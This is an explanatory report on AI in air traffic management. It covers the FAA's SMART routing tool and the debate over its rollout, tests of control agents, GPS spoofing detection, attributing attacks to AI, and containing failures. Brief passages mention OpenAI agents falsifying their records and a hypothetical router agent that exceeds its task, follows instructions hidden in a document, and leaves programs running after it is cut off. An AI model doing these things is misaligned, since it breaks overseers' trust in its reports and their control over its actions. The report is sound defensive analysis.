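It also predicts how storms will affect traffic. The FAA now closes airspace around bad weather in large rectangles, although storms have irregular shapes and often leave gaps that aircraft could safely use. SMART is meant to show those gaps and how they will change. Flying through the gaps saves time and fuel, but tighter closures give less protection against a wrong forecast than the large rectangles do.

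SMART uses predictive machine learning, not the generative kind behind chatbots, according to Davis in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* Some House Democrats fear that it could "hallucinate", or invent facts as chatbots sometimes do. Because SMART is predictive, it is more likely to make a bad forecast, such as when a gap between storms closes an hour earlier than it predicted.

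Several people can stop a bad recommendation. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, specialists in Washington study SMART's output and send suggestions to the FAA's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre forwards them to local air traffic facilities, where managers decide whether to use them. The new route then goes to the airline, which can also refuse it, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026).

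The controller who will handle the extra aircraft has no clear role in this chain. In a letter of 9 October 2026 on the U.S. House of Representatives website, lawmakers asked the FAA whether controllers could override a recommendation that their managers had already accepted. Controllers keep their authority over separation, so a controller with too many aircraft could still refuse to take more.

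AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA ruled out SMART as a cause of the November ground stop and said the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. If so, an intruder who took over SMART could corrupt its advice but could not use it to send a clearance to an aircraft.

### What the early figures show

The FAA started using the SMART tool at the three main airports around Washington on 21 September 2026. By 10 November it had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. The United States has more than 45,000 flights a day, according to Boston 25 News' *Senate Democrats demand clear-cut answers on what caused grounding of planes*, so SMART helped reroute roughly one in 12,500 flights nationwide over those 50 days.

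Some of the 180 flights that Ortutay and Funk attribute to the Washington trial were probably elsewhere. One flight that the FAA cites saved 42 minutes between Tampa and Dallas, a route far from Washington. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution also reports that the FAA extended SMART to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October.

Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026) notes that the FAA did not explain how it calculated the savings or what it compared them with. The comparison matters because nobody can observe the route a flight would have taken without SMART. If the FAA used the route in the original flight plan, it may be crediting SMART with shortcuts that a dispatcher or controller would have found anyway. An average over the rerouted flights also leaves out any delays they caused for other flights in the airspace they moved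 into.

Delta Air Lines reported that facilities in the Atlanta area accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86%. On 4 November alone, 29 Delta flights took new routes. The acceptance rate could be high because the advice was good or because busy managers approved it without much thought. To show which, the FAA would need to publish what happened after both the accepted and the rejected recommendations.

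### The dispute over the rollout

The FAA argues that it now reacts to congestion that it could prevent. Traffic managers piece together information from many screens and spreadsheets, and airlines and the FAA often plan from different data. On 1 December, FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress about a storm that moved faster than the agency's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find ways around it, which is plausible but hypothetical.

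The large airlines support SMART. The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, has taken no side on whether it works. The union says it cannot judge the tool's effect on controllers because it had no part in designing, testing or introducing it, according to Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). The union also says new technology should complement controllers' judgement and not replace it. Jim Starnes of a dispatchers' union, whose members would receive the suggested routes, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it was too early to know.

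House Democrats went further in a letter of 9 October, asking the FAA to pause SMART until it had explained how it tested the tool and trained staff. They wrote that some frontline workers had heard about the launch only days before, or not at all. Officials told NewsNation, Davis's outlet, that employees had received training before the tool went beyond Washington. Both accounts could be true if the FAA trained the specialists who run SMART but not the controllers who deal with the results.

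Twenty-three House Democrats wrote to GAO, the congressional auditor, on 13 October asking it to investigate SMART and FMDS. They want GAO to examine the FAA's safety assessments, its plans for testing and certifying the tools, and whether the FAA has set measurable standards for safety and reliability. They also question the choice of Washington's crowded airspace for the trial, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*. Their letter set no deadline.

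The FAA then extended SMART to all 22 regional centres on 10 November, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. In another letter on 24 November, Democrats called the tool "largely untested" and cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. The agency declined to comment on the letter, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*.

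Bedford told Congress that airlines and others had asked to try SMART on more routes and that a safety officer was working with the project. He also said the FAA was still validating the tool. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that Bedford named no benchmarks when a congressman asked which ones would show it was ready to expand.

The FAA's best argument is that SMART only helps with planning, which leaves time to correct a mistake. The tool is meant to cut delays, not to improve safety, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, so the safety question is whether it makes anything worse. The FAA's evidence is much weaker than its argument, because savings in time and fuel don't measure safety.

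### AI agents in an exam for trainee controllers

A British team has tested whether AI could do the controller's job itself. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) put two agents through part of the exam that trainees take at NATS, the British air navigation service provider. The trainees' course lasts five months, includes about 30 practice exercises and follows requirements set by Britain's aviation regulator.

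One agent, Hawk, follows a decision tree of rules drawn from expert interviews and training materials. The other, Falcon, plans a path for each aircraft and keeps adjusting the plans by trial and error to find safe and efficient ones. Neither agent is a language model.

Each agent controlled simulated traffic in three 30-minute exercises that the developers had kept hidden from it. The exercises were set in Medway, a fictional sector (a block of airspace that one controller or a small team handles). An instructor watched each run, graded it on a four-point scale and wrote a report. A certified assessor then read the reports and gave a final grade of satisfactory or unsatisfactory in each area. A candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass.

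| Area | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling (instructing aircraft effectively) | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination (handing aircraft over as agreed) | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

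Falcon passed in only one area, where its designers had required every plan to produce the right result. Hawk improved between January and August because its developers used the assessor's comments to rewrite its rules. For example, they made it spot conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner.

Both agents kept aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, as required. But the safety grades also reflect whether trainees ensure separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller then does nothing more. For example, one aircraft may be climbing across another's path and seem likely to pass seven miles behind it. A careful controller stops the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until they have crossed, in case the wind changes or a pilot is slow to respond.

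In 90 minutes of exercises, the assessor found one unsafe clearance by Hawk and six failures to ensure separation, or about one fault every 13 minutes. Both agents would have scored perfectly on a safety test that counted only breaches of the minimum distance. This is a strong reason to have experienced controllers judge such systems.

The grades seem fairly reliable. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and they were about as consistent in scoring agents as in scoring trainees.

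Even so, this was a simplified version of the job. The agents sent instructions by computer, so nobody tested them on radio conversation, and the exam also left out human factors such as recovering from mistakes. A pass would have put an agent level with a trainee near the start of training. The results are also weak evidence of how a current language model would do, since Hawk and Falcon work quite differently.

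### How an advisory system can still cause harm

Phillip Buckendorf, who heads Air Space Intelligence, says of the people using SMART that "they are the decider, they are the judge" (KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026)). Leaving the decision to them is reassuring only if they can tell when SMART's advice is good and when it is bad.

People tend to follow automated advice too readily, a habit psychologists call automation bias. The lawmakers' October letter cites a 2010 research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found the bias in experts as well as beginners and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. People also monitor automation less well when they are also handling other tasks, which is a concern in air traffic control because it has been short of staff for years.

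Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman found a similar problem among experienced controllers in simulator experiments published in 2005. A tool that warned of conflicts between aircraft improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload as long as it was reliable. But when it was wrong, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than they were without the tool.

SMART's users usually have hours to think and are not keeping aircraft apart, so they should find it easier to question a suggestion. But nobody can check 200 streams of data by hand, so a reviewer can often judge only whether the advice looks reasonable. If the advice is right 99 times out of 100, careful checking will nearly always seem like wasted effort.

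A reliable tool can also weaken the skills people need when it fails. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, after finding an increase in manual handling errors. Traffic managers who had always relied on SMART might likewise struggle to manage traffic on a stormy afternoon without it, though SMART is too new for anyone to have seen this happen.

### An example with too many aircraft in one sector

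Suppose a line of thunderstorms has a northern and a southern gap, in different sectors. SMART predicts that both will stay open all evening and recommends sending 50 flights an hour through each. The specialists in Washington see nothing wrong, because both gaps are open and traffic is within limits. The command centre, local managers and airlines all accept the plan.

The northern gap then closes an hour early, and its traffic turns south. Each aircraft takes 12 minutes to cross the southern sector, so when 50 an hour were entering, about 10 were there at once. With 100 an hour entering, the number climbs towards 20. If the sector's limit is 15, the number passes it about six minutes after the extra aircraft start to arrive.

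A controller's work grows faster than the number of aircraft. Ten aircraft form 45 pairs that might conflict, and 20 form 190. Radio time is also limited. At 30 seconds of talk per flight, 50 flights an hour take up 25 minutes. If pilots steering around storms need 40 seconds each, 100 flights an hour would take 67 minutes, which is impossible. Pilots would talk over one another, and aircraft would arrive before the controller had dealt with the previous ones.

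People can still reduce the load at this stage. A supervisor can bring in a second controller or split the sector in two. Neighbouring controllers can slow or hold aircraft, and the command centre can stop departures that would add to the queue. They only need to see that the sector is filling up to do this, even if nobody knows that SMART was wrong.

The FAA's existing traffic software counts the aircraft expected in each sector and warns managers when the number is too high. It would not have exposed the mistake in advance, because the flight plans showed traffic divided between the gaps, but it should react as aircraft change course. FMDS will eventually replace this software, and SMART is designed as part of FMDS. SMART's advice and the warning might then rely on the same data, so a single fault could affect both unless the FAA keeps a separate count.

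If two aircraft still end up on a collision course, the controller's screen shows an alert, usually a minute or two ahead. After that, the TCAS equipment on board, which a bad traffic forecast cannot affect, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

These last protections have failed before. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert. He noticed the danger less than a minute before the collision and told the airliner's crew to descend. The airliner's TCAS issued an instruction to climb, but the crew followed the controller, while the cargo jet descended on its own TCAS instruction. International rules now clearly require pilots to follow TCAS when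 it conflicts with a controller.

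## How would anyone notice an attack, and tell whether an AI was behind it?

People usually catch false data by comparing it with something an attacker has not touched. A crew can check the satellite position against a ground beacon, and a network engineer can check tonight's traffic against last week's. A mismatch shows that something is wrong but seldom who caused it. To find out whether an AI was involved, investigators would need other records, and private companies hold many of those.

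### In the aircraft

Suppose an airliner has been flying for three hours, and GPS puts it 40 miles east of the position that inertial navigation gives. Inertial systems typically drift by 1 to 2 miles an hour, according to Honeywell Aerospace's *Spoofing and Jamming*, so this one should be off by about 3 to 6 miles. Drift could explain a four-mile gap but not a 40-mile one. The crew can then tune a ground beacon to check their distance from it. If the beacon is 25 miles away but would be 60 miles from the GPS position, GPS is wrong.

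Clock errors can also reveal spoofing. OPSGROUP advises crews to compare the time on the aircraft's instruments with a watch and to check the GPS date, since a changed date often means the receiver will have trouble recovering. The FAA's *AIM* (2024), a manual for pilots, lists another sign: other crews reporting clock errors or asking controllers for headings.

All this relies on busy people remembering to check. According to AIN's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Events Present Growing Danger* (2024), OPSGROUP's experts said in early 2024 that most aircraft could not detect a faked GPS position. FAA slides (2016) rate receivers' own check of the satellites as only partially effective against spoofing.

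Some inertial units automatically compare their own position with the GPS position. Honeywell Aerospace's *Inertial Reference Systems and GPS Spoofing* reports that, in the company's own tests, one unit rejected a false GPS position that moved 3 nautical miles in six minutes, and another rejected one that moved 60 nautical miles in an hour. Those are false speeds of 30 and 60 knots, far more than inertial drift could produce. Honeywell says results may vary with the spoofing and the receiver.

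Inertial navigation is not always independent of GPS, however, because many units use GPS to correct their drift. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) warns that false GPS positions can cause errors to build up in the inertial system itself. The crew would then be checking GPS against a position affected by the same error. A purely inertial position avoids this problem but drifts over time.

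The same paper proposes a check based only on signal strength, which standard receivers already measure. Real signals come from satellites all over the sky, so their strengths change in different but predictable ways as an antenna tilts. Signals from a single transmitter on the ground would not fit that pattern.

### Across the airspace

Analysts who search ADS-B broadcasts for interference often look for poor accuracy ratings. This method can miss spoofing, because a receiver that accepts a false signal may give the resulting position a high rating.

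*Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (Park, Lee and Son, 2026) applies a different method to 607 million broadcasts from aircraft over Northeast Asia. The method first flags positions that imply an impossible speed, above 650 metres per second (about 1,260 knots). Many of these are false alarms, because clock drift in the ground receivers can make an aircraft seem to cover a normal distance in far too little time. The second step therefore ignores speed and checks whether each flagged position lies off the path formed by the aircraft's other broadcasts. The last step looks for several aircraft with such errors in the same area at about the same time.

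A notice to pilots warned of unreliable GPS around Incheon, South Korea, from 29 December 2025 to 31 January 2026. The method detected 250 events involving 817 aircraft in that period and none in the four weeks before. More than 99% of the suspect positions carried a good accuracy rating, so a search for poor ratings would have missed nearly all of them. The notice is only a rough check on the method, because outsiders don't know exactly when the interference took place.

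On 5 January, 6 of the 14 aircraft that crossed one area near Seoul broadcast suspect positions. The other 8 seemed unaffected, perhaps because they carried different equipment. A crew with a false position might therefore ask the crew of a nearby aircraft about GPS and hear that it was working normally.

Satellites in low orbit can help find the transmitter. They are usually far enough from the interference to pick up genuine GPS signals, which they can use to synchronise their recordings, according to *GPU-accelerated Direct Geolocation of GNSS Interference* (2025). Analysts then compare the recordings to work out where the false signal came from.

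### In ground networks

On the ground, security staff look for traffic, logins or messages that depart from the usual pattern. If an administrator's account logs in from an unfamiliar country at 3 a.m., that is reason enough to phone the administrator. But a fault is often the cause of strange behaviour. During the November 2026 ground stop, the FAA's technology chief, Rebecca Guy, said two sites were "pinging our network at a very high rate", according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026). An engineer could easily have mistaken this for an attack, because criminals flood networks on purpose in much the same way.

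For years, many of the FAA's systems were not monitored closely enough for anyone to notice an attack as it happened. A 2024 inspection found no near real-time security monitoring on 62 of 85 air traffic systems, according to a July 2026 report by GAO. The reason given was "air traffic and safety concerns", presumably a fear that monitoring tools might disrupt equipment controllers were using. By mid-2026 the FAA said it had added monitoring to 20 of the 62 and was still working on 35. The other seven were retired, due for retirement or technically unsuitable.

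The same report describes gaps in the logging of administrator accounts, which can change far more than ordinary ones. Auditors found three systems that did not log what administrators did. On two, the FAA could not show that anyone had reviewed the logs that did exist. The FAA judged the risk low and said other safeguards made up for it. Still, an intruder who stole one of these accounts, whether a person or an AI agent, might leave little evidence.

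### The September 2026 audit

GAO's next audit, GAO-26-108439, covered threats to aviation radio signals. The FAA had not completed formal risk assessments for seven of the eight signal-dependent systems GAO examined, Ryan reports. Without those assessments, the FAA may not know which weaknesses to fix first.

The FAA also had no defined way to detect all of these threats in real time. Tools for round-the-clock monitoring exist, but officials told GAO that a tight budget was a key obstacle to getting them. The agency therefore investigates only after someone reports a problem. Crews seldom report routine interference, so reports are a poor measure of how often it happens, but they are more useful for learning of serious trouble because crews are more likely to report something that frightened them.

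Data link systems cannot reliably prove who sent a message because their authentication is weak. In GAO's example, an attacker sends a false message cancelling a clearance. A puzzled crew could check by voice, but a believable message might give them no reason to. *Senator warns FAA over insecure air traffic control links* adds that the two message systems predate modern security and lack common encryption safeguards. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message, but for safety it matters more that a crew can be sure the controller sent it.

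The FAA also had no set procedures for sharing information with airlines and other non-federal partners outside its existing working groups, even though airline crews may be the first to notice an attack.

GAO made nine recommendations, and the Department of Transportation accepted all of them on the FAA's behalf. The work may still be slow. The FAA also agreed to the 2024 recommendation to monitor its ground systems, but had not fully carried it out as of June 2026.

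### Why most alarms would be false

Better monitoring can also produce false alerts. Inside GNSS, a satellite navigation publication, argues that spoofing detectors must produce them very rarely.

The FAA handles about 44,000 flights a day. A detector that checked all of them, caught every real attack and wrongly flagged just 0.1% of normal flights would raise 44 false alarms a day. If someone attacked one flight a month, staff would face about 1,320 false alarms for each real one, so any given alarm would have less than a 0.1% chance of being real. If each alarm took 20 minutes to check, staff would spend nearly 15 hours a day on them. After a few months, they would probably stop taking the alarms seriously, much as some pilots have learned to silence false terrain warnings.

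A second check helps a great deal if it is independent, meaning that it does not tend to fail for the same reasons as the first. The table covers 30 days with one real attack and assumes that both checks catch it. The second check wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms it receives, except where a shared fault causes both checks to err.

| Checks used | False alarms left after 30 days | Chance that an alarm is real |
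|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 1,320 | 1 in 1,321 |
| Both, fully independent | About 13 | About 1 in 14 |
| Both, but a shared fault causes half of the first check's false alarms | About 667 | About 1 in 668 |

Thirteen false alarms a month is manageable. The last row shows how important it is for the checks to be independent. Comparing GPS with an inertial system that GPS has already corrupted may add almost nothing as a second check.

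Requiring two confirmations also misses more attacks. If each check independently catches 90% of them, both will catch only 81%. It might make sense to do a quick radar check after the first alarm, but to wait until a second source agrees before diverting any flight.

Park and colleagues' data show the same effect in practice. In the four weeks before the Korean notice, their speed check flagged 1,652 of 6,210 aircraft. Checking each position against the aircraft's own path cut the number to 60, and requiring several aircraft to show errors at the same time left no events. The last step suits military spoofing, which affects whole regions, but it would filter out an attack on a single aircraft.

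The same detector's alarms are much more likely to be correct where attacks are common. If spoofing affects 100 of every 1,000 flights through a region near a war, the detector would flag all 100 and about one unaffected flight, so about 99% of its alarms would be correct. A crew should therefore take an alarm over the Black Sea more seriously than an identical one over Kansas.

### Two cases of blaming AI too early

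Base rates also matter when assigning blame. Aviation computers often fail through ordinary faults and sometimes through crime, and no failure so far has a proven AI cause. Evidence that is merely consistent with an AI cause is therefore not enough to show that an AI caused the next failure.

Christian Perry, the head of an AI detection company, blamed AI for the September 2025 attack on European check-in systems, but he argued only from what AI can do. WGCU quotes him as saying that it can search large systems for weaknesses in minutes and then "copy normal user behavior so it doesn't raise any alarms". Both are possible, but the second claim would let someone treat a lack of traces as a sign of AI.

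Hackers also have simpler ways in that don't require AI. Reported aviation incidents have involved unpatched software, poorly separated networks and unchanged default passwords, according to Biometric Update's *Federal audit finds major gaps in US aviation cybersecurity oversight*. An AI might still have found these weaknesses faster, but the public evidence does not settle whether one did in the 2025 attack.

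The claim about the November 2026 ground stop was based on timing. In *Entire US Airspace Shut Down*, published the same day, Tangermann (2026) asked whether it was a coincidence that the FAA had just rolled out its SMART routing tool nationwide, but said it was unclear whether the two were connected. Carr reports in *Could the FAA's AI Rollout be Connected to the National Ground Stop?* that Homeland Security secretary Markwayne Mullin, when asked about AI, replied that "you just can't rule out anything at this point".

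It was reasonable to check SMART, since system failures often come from recent changes. But "can't rule out" was true of nearly every possible cause that evening, so it was no evidence that SMART was the cause. The developer's quick denial was not strong evidence either, because nobody had publicly identified the fault. The next day the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said there was no evidence of anything AI-related (Berger and Rose, 2026, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*). Bedford had championed the tool, so he too had an interest in clearing it.

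The case against an AI cause became strong once engineers traced the flood to its source. The change the technician made in Arkansas that afternoon was much closer to the failure than SMART was.

### Which records could show that an AI acted?

Investigators would have to establish that an AI took the harmful action and then find out what it had been told to do. They would probably need three kinds of record.

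| Record | Who usually holds it | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network logs | The FAA, airport, airline or contractor whose system was hit | Which account did what, when and from where | A person or an ordinary program can leave the same traces |
| Agent logs | The company running the agent | The task, what the agent read and each action it took | The company may be at fault itself, or may not have kept them |
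| The AI provider's records | The company that supplies the model | Which customer sent which requests, and the model's replies | The provider may have deleted them or face privacy limits |

Suppose a false notice closes an airport's only long runway, and network logs show that it came from a contractor's account. The sender could be a dishonest employee, someone with a stolen password or an AI agent. Speed would not prove that an AI was responsible, because simple programs are fast too, as the November flood of messages showed.

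The contractor's agent logs might then show that its agent filed the notice at 14:02, and what led to it. If an employee had told the agent to close the runway, that person used it to carry out the attack. If its task was to tidy up expired notices, the agent made a mistake or went beyond its job. If the agent had opened a document containing hidden instructions, that would point to an outsider. A pilot couldn't distinguish these three cases by reading the notice.

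The provider's records are a useful cross-check because the contractor cannot edit them. Investigators should also trust an automatic record of commands over an agent's own account of what it did, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their records.

Each organisation may see only part of an attack. Hugging Face had announced its break-in four days before OpenAI connected it with OpenAI's own agents, which would be a long delay with flights at stake. Repairs can also destroy evidence. OpenAI's staff had earlier wiped a message board used by agents when they rebuilt a service, and an airport rushing to reopen check-in might wipe its logs in the same way.

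Access to even ordinary network logs can be disputed, as it was after the November ground stop. "I can't get the logs because they own it," transportation secretary Sean Duffy told senators about L3Harris, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026). L3Harris says FAA officials read the logs at its headquarters, but that does not give the government a copy that outside experts can test. MeriTalk reports that Duffy has suggested bringing in another firm, such as AT&T or Verizon, to help monitor the network, which would give the government a second source of records.

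If the interference came from a transmitter, investigators would first locate it, but they would still have to find out who controlled it. Estonia and Finland blame Russia for jamming in their region, and Russia denies it. To show that an AI was in control, investigators would need records from the computer that operated the transmitter.

It would be hardest to tell whether an AI was involved if the attacker ran a freely downloadable model on private computers. No AI provider would have records of the attack, and the attacker would hold the only logs of what the AI did. Unless police seized the computers before anyone wiped them, investigators might learn exactly what happened to the airport's systems but never find out whether a person or an AI had typed the commands.

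## How can the damage be contained while aircraft are in the air?

Air traffic control can't shut down a computer system it no longer trusts and stop work, because aircraft already in the air still have to land. Transportation secretary Sean Duffy said of the November 2026 failure that "we shut down the airspace" (Bohrer and D'Innocenzio, *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights thousands of miles*, 2026), but about 3,500 aircraft were still flying in it. Controllers have to land such aircraft with whatever still works, while engineers stop the cause of the failure without disabling equipment the controllers need.

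### Stopping departures

A ground stop holds aircraft on the ground so that no more are put at risk. Under the FAA's *Section 13. Ground Stop(s)*, it overrides every other traffic measure, and no aircraft it covers may leave without approval from whoever ordered it. A local facility can order one for its own area if it expects the trouble to last no more than 30 minutes. The FAA's command centre handles anything wider or longer. An order can be limited to aircraft with certain equipment, so during GPS jamming the FAA could hold only those with no other way to navigate.

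Staff are supposed to consider milder measures before ordering a ground stop, which takes time. In November, 18 minutes passed between the first instability and the ground stop. At the average US rate of about 44,000 flights a day, some 550 aircraft take off in that time.

Flights from abroad also matter, because an aircraft leaving Frankfurt for Chicago might arrive nine hours later during the same failure. European authorities held US-bound departures for part of the evening at the FAA's request, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When the Skies Stop* (2026). Military Aerospace reports that the FAA let critical military, police and emergency flights continue.

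Aircraft already in the air could continue to their destinations or divert. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, controllers instead told all aircraft to land as soon as possible. Letting flights continue spreads the landings over several hours and many airports, which is usually safer when radios are unreliable. If an attack were getting worse quickly, landing early might be better.

### Passing traffic to other controllers

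The FAA's *Air Traffic Control Operational Readiness and Contingency Planning* (2024) requires every FAA facility to have a plan for losing its equipment. A facility issues an "ATC-Alert" when it is working normally but one more failure could stop it. It declares "ATC-Limited" when it has lost part of its service or its controllers have moved elsewhere, and "ATC-Zero" when it can no longer provide service.

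After an ATC-Zero declaration, neighbouring facilities check that every aircraft in the affected airspace is accounted for or under another facility's control. A crisis team decides whether to hand over the airspace, redirect radio and radar feeds, or send controllers to another building with their headsets. If a facility stops responding altogether, staff try its office telephones and may ask local police to check on it.

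Controllers may also space aircraft further apart to give themselves more time to spot mistakes. The airspace then holds far fewer aircraft, which is another reason to stop departures first. A single line of aircraft flying at 450 knots delivers 90 an hour when they are 5 nautical miles apart and 45 when they are 10 miles apart.

These methods have worked when one facility failed. Flying's *Keeping the Lights On* describes neighbouring facilities taking over the airspace of a regional centre that closed because of Covid-19. *A Two-Hour Equipment Failure at One FAA Facility Grounded Flights Across Nine* (de Vries, 2026) reports that the Minneapolis centre lost radar and voice communications for about two hours in August 2026. This led to a ground stop at the city's main airport and delays across nine states.

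A wider attack would be harder to manage because neighbouring facilities might be in trouble too, as many were in November. The FAA's order mentions separate plans for agency-wide systems, but its detailed steps cover a single facility getting help from others. The regional centres all have the same main support, the command centre in Virginia, which each is meant to call on first. An attacker who also disabled the command centre would leave them all without that help.

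Handing over airspace also takes longer than some failures last. In 2025 the Denver centre lost its main and backup radio frequencies for about 90 seconds, and controllers used an emergency frequency, Fortune reports. Controllers handling Newark's traffic lost both radar and radio that spring. An insider quoted in Fortune's *Newark radar failure left air traffic controllers blind for 90 seconds* said there were no fail-safes and controllers had to wait. In the first moments of a failure, safety depends on the instructions controllers have already given. This is why British instructors marked down AI agents that kept aircraft apart but would have needed to intervene again. Near an airport, a tower without radios can signal with coloured lights, and pilots can reply by rocking their wings, according to Chokshi.

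An FAA order requires each facility to rehearse its plan every year and keep a paper copy in the control room. The paper copy would be useful if an intruder had altered the electronic one. The order's examples of what might trigger an exercise include the loss of radios, radar, power or staff, but not false data, so a facility could meet the requirement every year without rehearsing a failure in which the screens look normal.

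### Navigating without satellites

When GPS fails, controllers can watch an aircraft on radar and tell the crew which heading to fly. This takes up radio time, so it works for a few aircraft but not for a full sector. *GNSS RFI Mitigation* (Berz, 2026), written for the European air traffic body EUROCONTROL, suggests using flight plans to count in advance how many aircraft would need such help. If there are too many, controllers could let fewer flights into the sector.

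Crews can also prevent some of the trouble. Berz describes tablet software that shows areas of interference much as a weather map shows storms. Pilots can switch off GPS before entering such an area and turn it back on afterwards, so false signals don't reach the aircraft's other systems.

Airliners' main backup uses DME beacons. The distance to one beacon puts the aircraft somewhere on a circle, and the distance to a second narrows this to the two points where the circles cross. The navigation computer already has an approximate position for the aircraft, so it can rule out one of them. In Europe, en-route coverage is good, and over 90% of commercial flights can navigate this way, according to Berz.

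Backup navigation coverage in the United States is less complete. The FAA's *Backup Navigation During a GPS Disruption* (2025) lists gaps at high altitude and near airports and states that "there is no complete backup for GPS". By July 2025 the FAA had opened 17 of 126 planned new distance measuring equipment (DME) sites, and it plans to open the rest by 2035.

Aircraft without this equipment, mostly private ones, depend on VOR beacons as a backup. The FAA has been removing these beacons even as interference has spread. By July 2025 it had shut down 200 and planned to remove another 102, leaving 594. To compensate, it is approving many of the remaining beacons for use out to 70 nautical miles instead of 40 at 5,000 feet above the ground, which roughly triples the area each one covers. It has also kept most of the beacons in the western mountains.

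The smaller network has limits. Coverage may have gaps below 5,000 feet. Pilots should be within 100 nautical miles of one of 194 airports where they can land without GPS, but a light aircraft flying at 120 knots would need 50 minutes to fly that far. The usual fuel reserve for a private flight on instruments is 45 minutes, and the FAA does not require pilots to carry extra fuel for a GPS failure. AOPA's *A Minimum Operational Network (MON) of VORs* describes the network as a way to land safely, not to travel efficiently with only VOR equipment. The objection is therefore stronger for a long outage than for the first few hours, when the main aim is to get aircraft down.

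European authorities have similar plans, but their national networks differ. Ground beacons are scarce in some areas, and countries' contingency plans vary, according to EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026). European rules are due to restrict conventional procedures, including basic instrument landings, from 2030, but EASA now intends to amend those rules. A separate plan by EASA and the airlines' association IATA calls for a minimum network of traditional beacons, according to Airport Industry-News' *EASA publishes plan to mitigate risks posed by GNSS interference*.

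Keeping the beacons may not be enough if interference also makes them harder to maintain. EASA and EUROCONTROL report that, in very severe cases, interference has disrupted the flights that check the beacons' accuracy. Airports also need equipment that lets aircraft land without GPS. Hunt reports that Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, for a month in 2024 while the airport improved its ground-based landing aids.

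### How long inertial navigation stays accurate

US airline rules require the error in inertial navigation to grow by no more than 2 nautical miles an hour on 95% of flights lasting up to 10 hours, according to CustomsMobile's *Appendix G to Part 121*. Many systems are more accurate than this, but the error may grow faster on a few flights.

Suppose an aircraft has an exact position when it loses GPS, and its position error grows steadily by 2 nautical miles an hour. Navigation standards specify how close to its route an aircraft must stay for at least 95% of the flight. A common European en-route limit is 5 nautical miles, as the FAA's *AC 90-96A CHG 1* (2010) explains. In the US, the limit is typically 2 nautical miles for en-route procedures, 1 for arrivals and departures, and 0.3 for the last part of a satellite-guided approach.

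| Time without GPS | Error (nautical miles) | European en route (5) | US en route (2) | Arrival or departure (1) | Final approach (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.5 | Within | Within | Within | Too large |
| 30 minutes | 1.0 | Within | Within | At the limit | Too large |
| 60 minutes | 2.0 | Within | At the limit | Too large | Too large |

The drift exceeds the final-approach limit after 9 minutes but takes two and a half hours to reach the European en-route limit. In practice the margins are smaller, because the limits must also cover errors in steering and in the cockpit displays. But some of the drift may be along the route, where it does not push the aircraft sideways.

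Inertial navigation can therefore take most flights out of an area of interference, but a crew landing in cloud needs something more precise, such as an instrument landing system. The calculation also assumes that the starting position was correct. If false GPS data had already shifted the inertial position by 10 miles, the drift would add to that error.

### Stopping an AI agent

Suppose a contractor uses an AI agent to maintain the routers in an air traffic network, and the agent starts sending out settings that make controllers' radios cut out. The FAA stops departures, and engineers have four main ways to try to stop the agent.

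| Action | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the agent's credentials (its passwords and digital keys) | New logins from that account | Open sessions, or access through other accounts |
| Cut the agent's connections | Commands sent by the known route | Commands sent by another route |
| Isolate the affected network | Spread to other networks | Harm inside the isolated network |
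| Have the AI provider block the agent | Further decisions by the model | Programs the agent has already started |

Engineers would usually revoke the AI agent's credentials and cut its connections first, because both are quick and should do little harm to anything else. They would also need to look for accounts or programs the agent had created.

Isolating the network is risky because controllers' radios and radar may depend on it. If the radios are cutting out only occasionally, leaving the network connected for an hour or two while most aircraft land might be safer. Waiting is more dangerous if the agent is changing the aircraft positions on controllers' screens. Controllers would then have to stop relying on those screens immediately while engineers cut off the false data.

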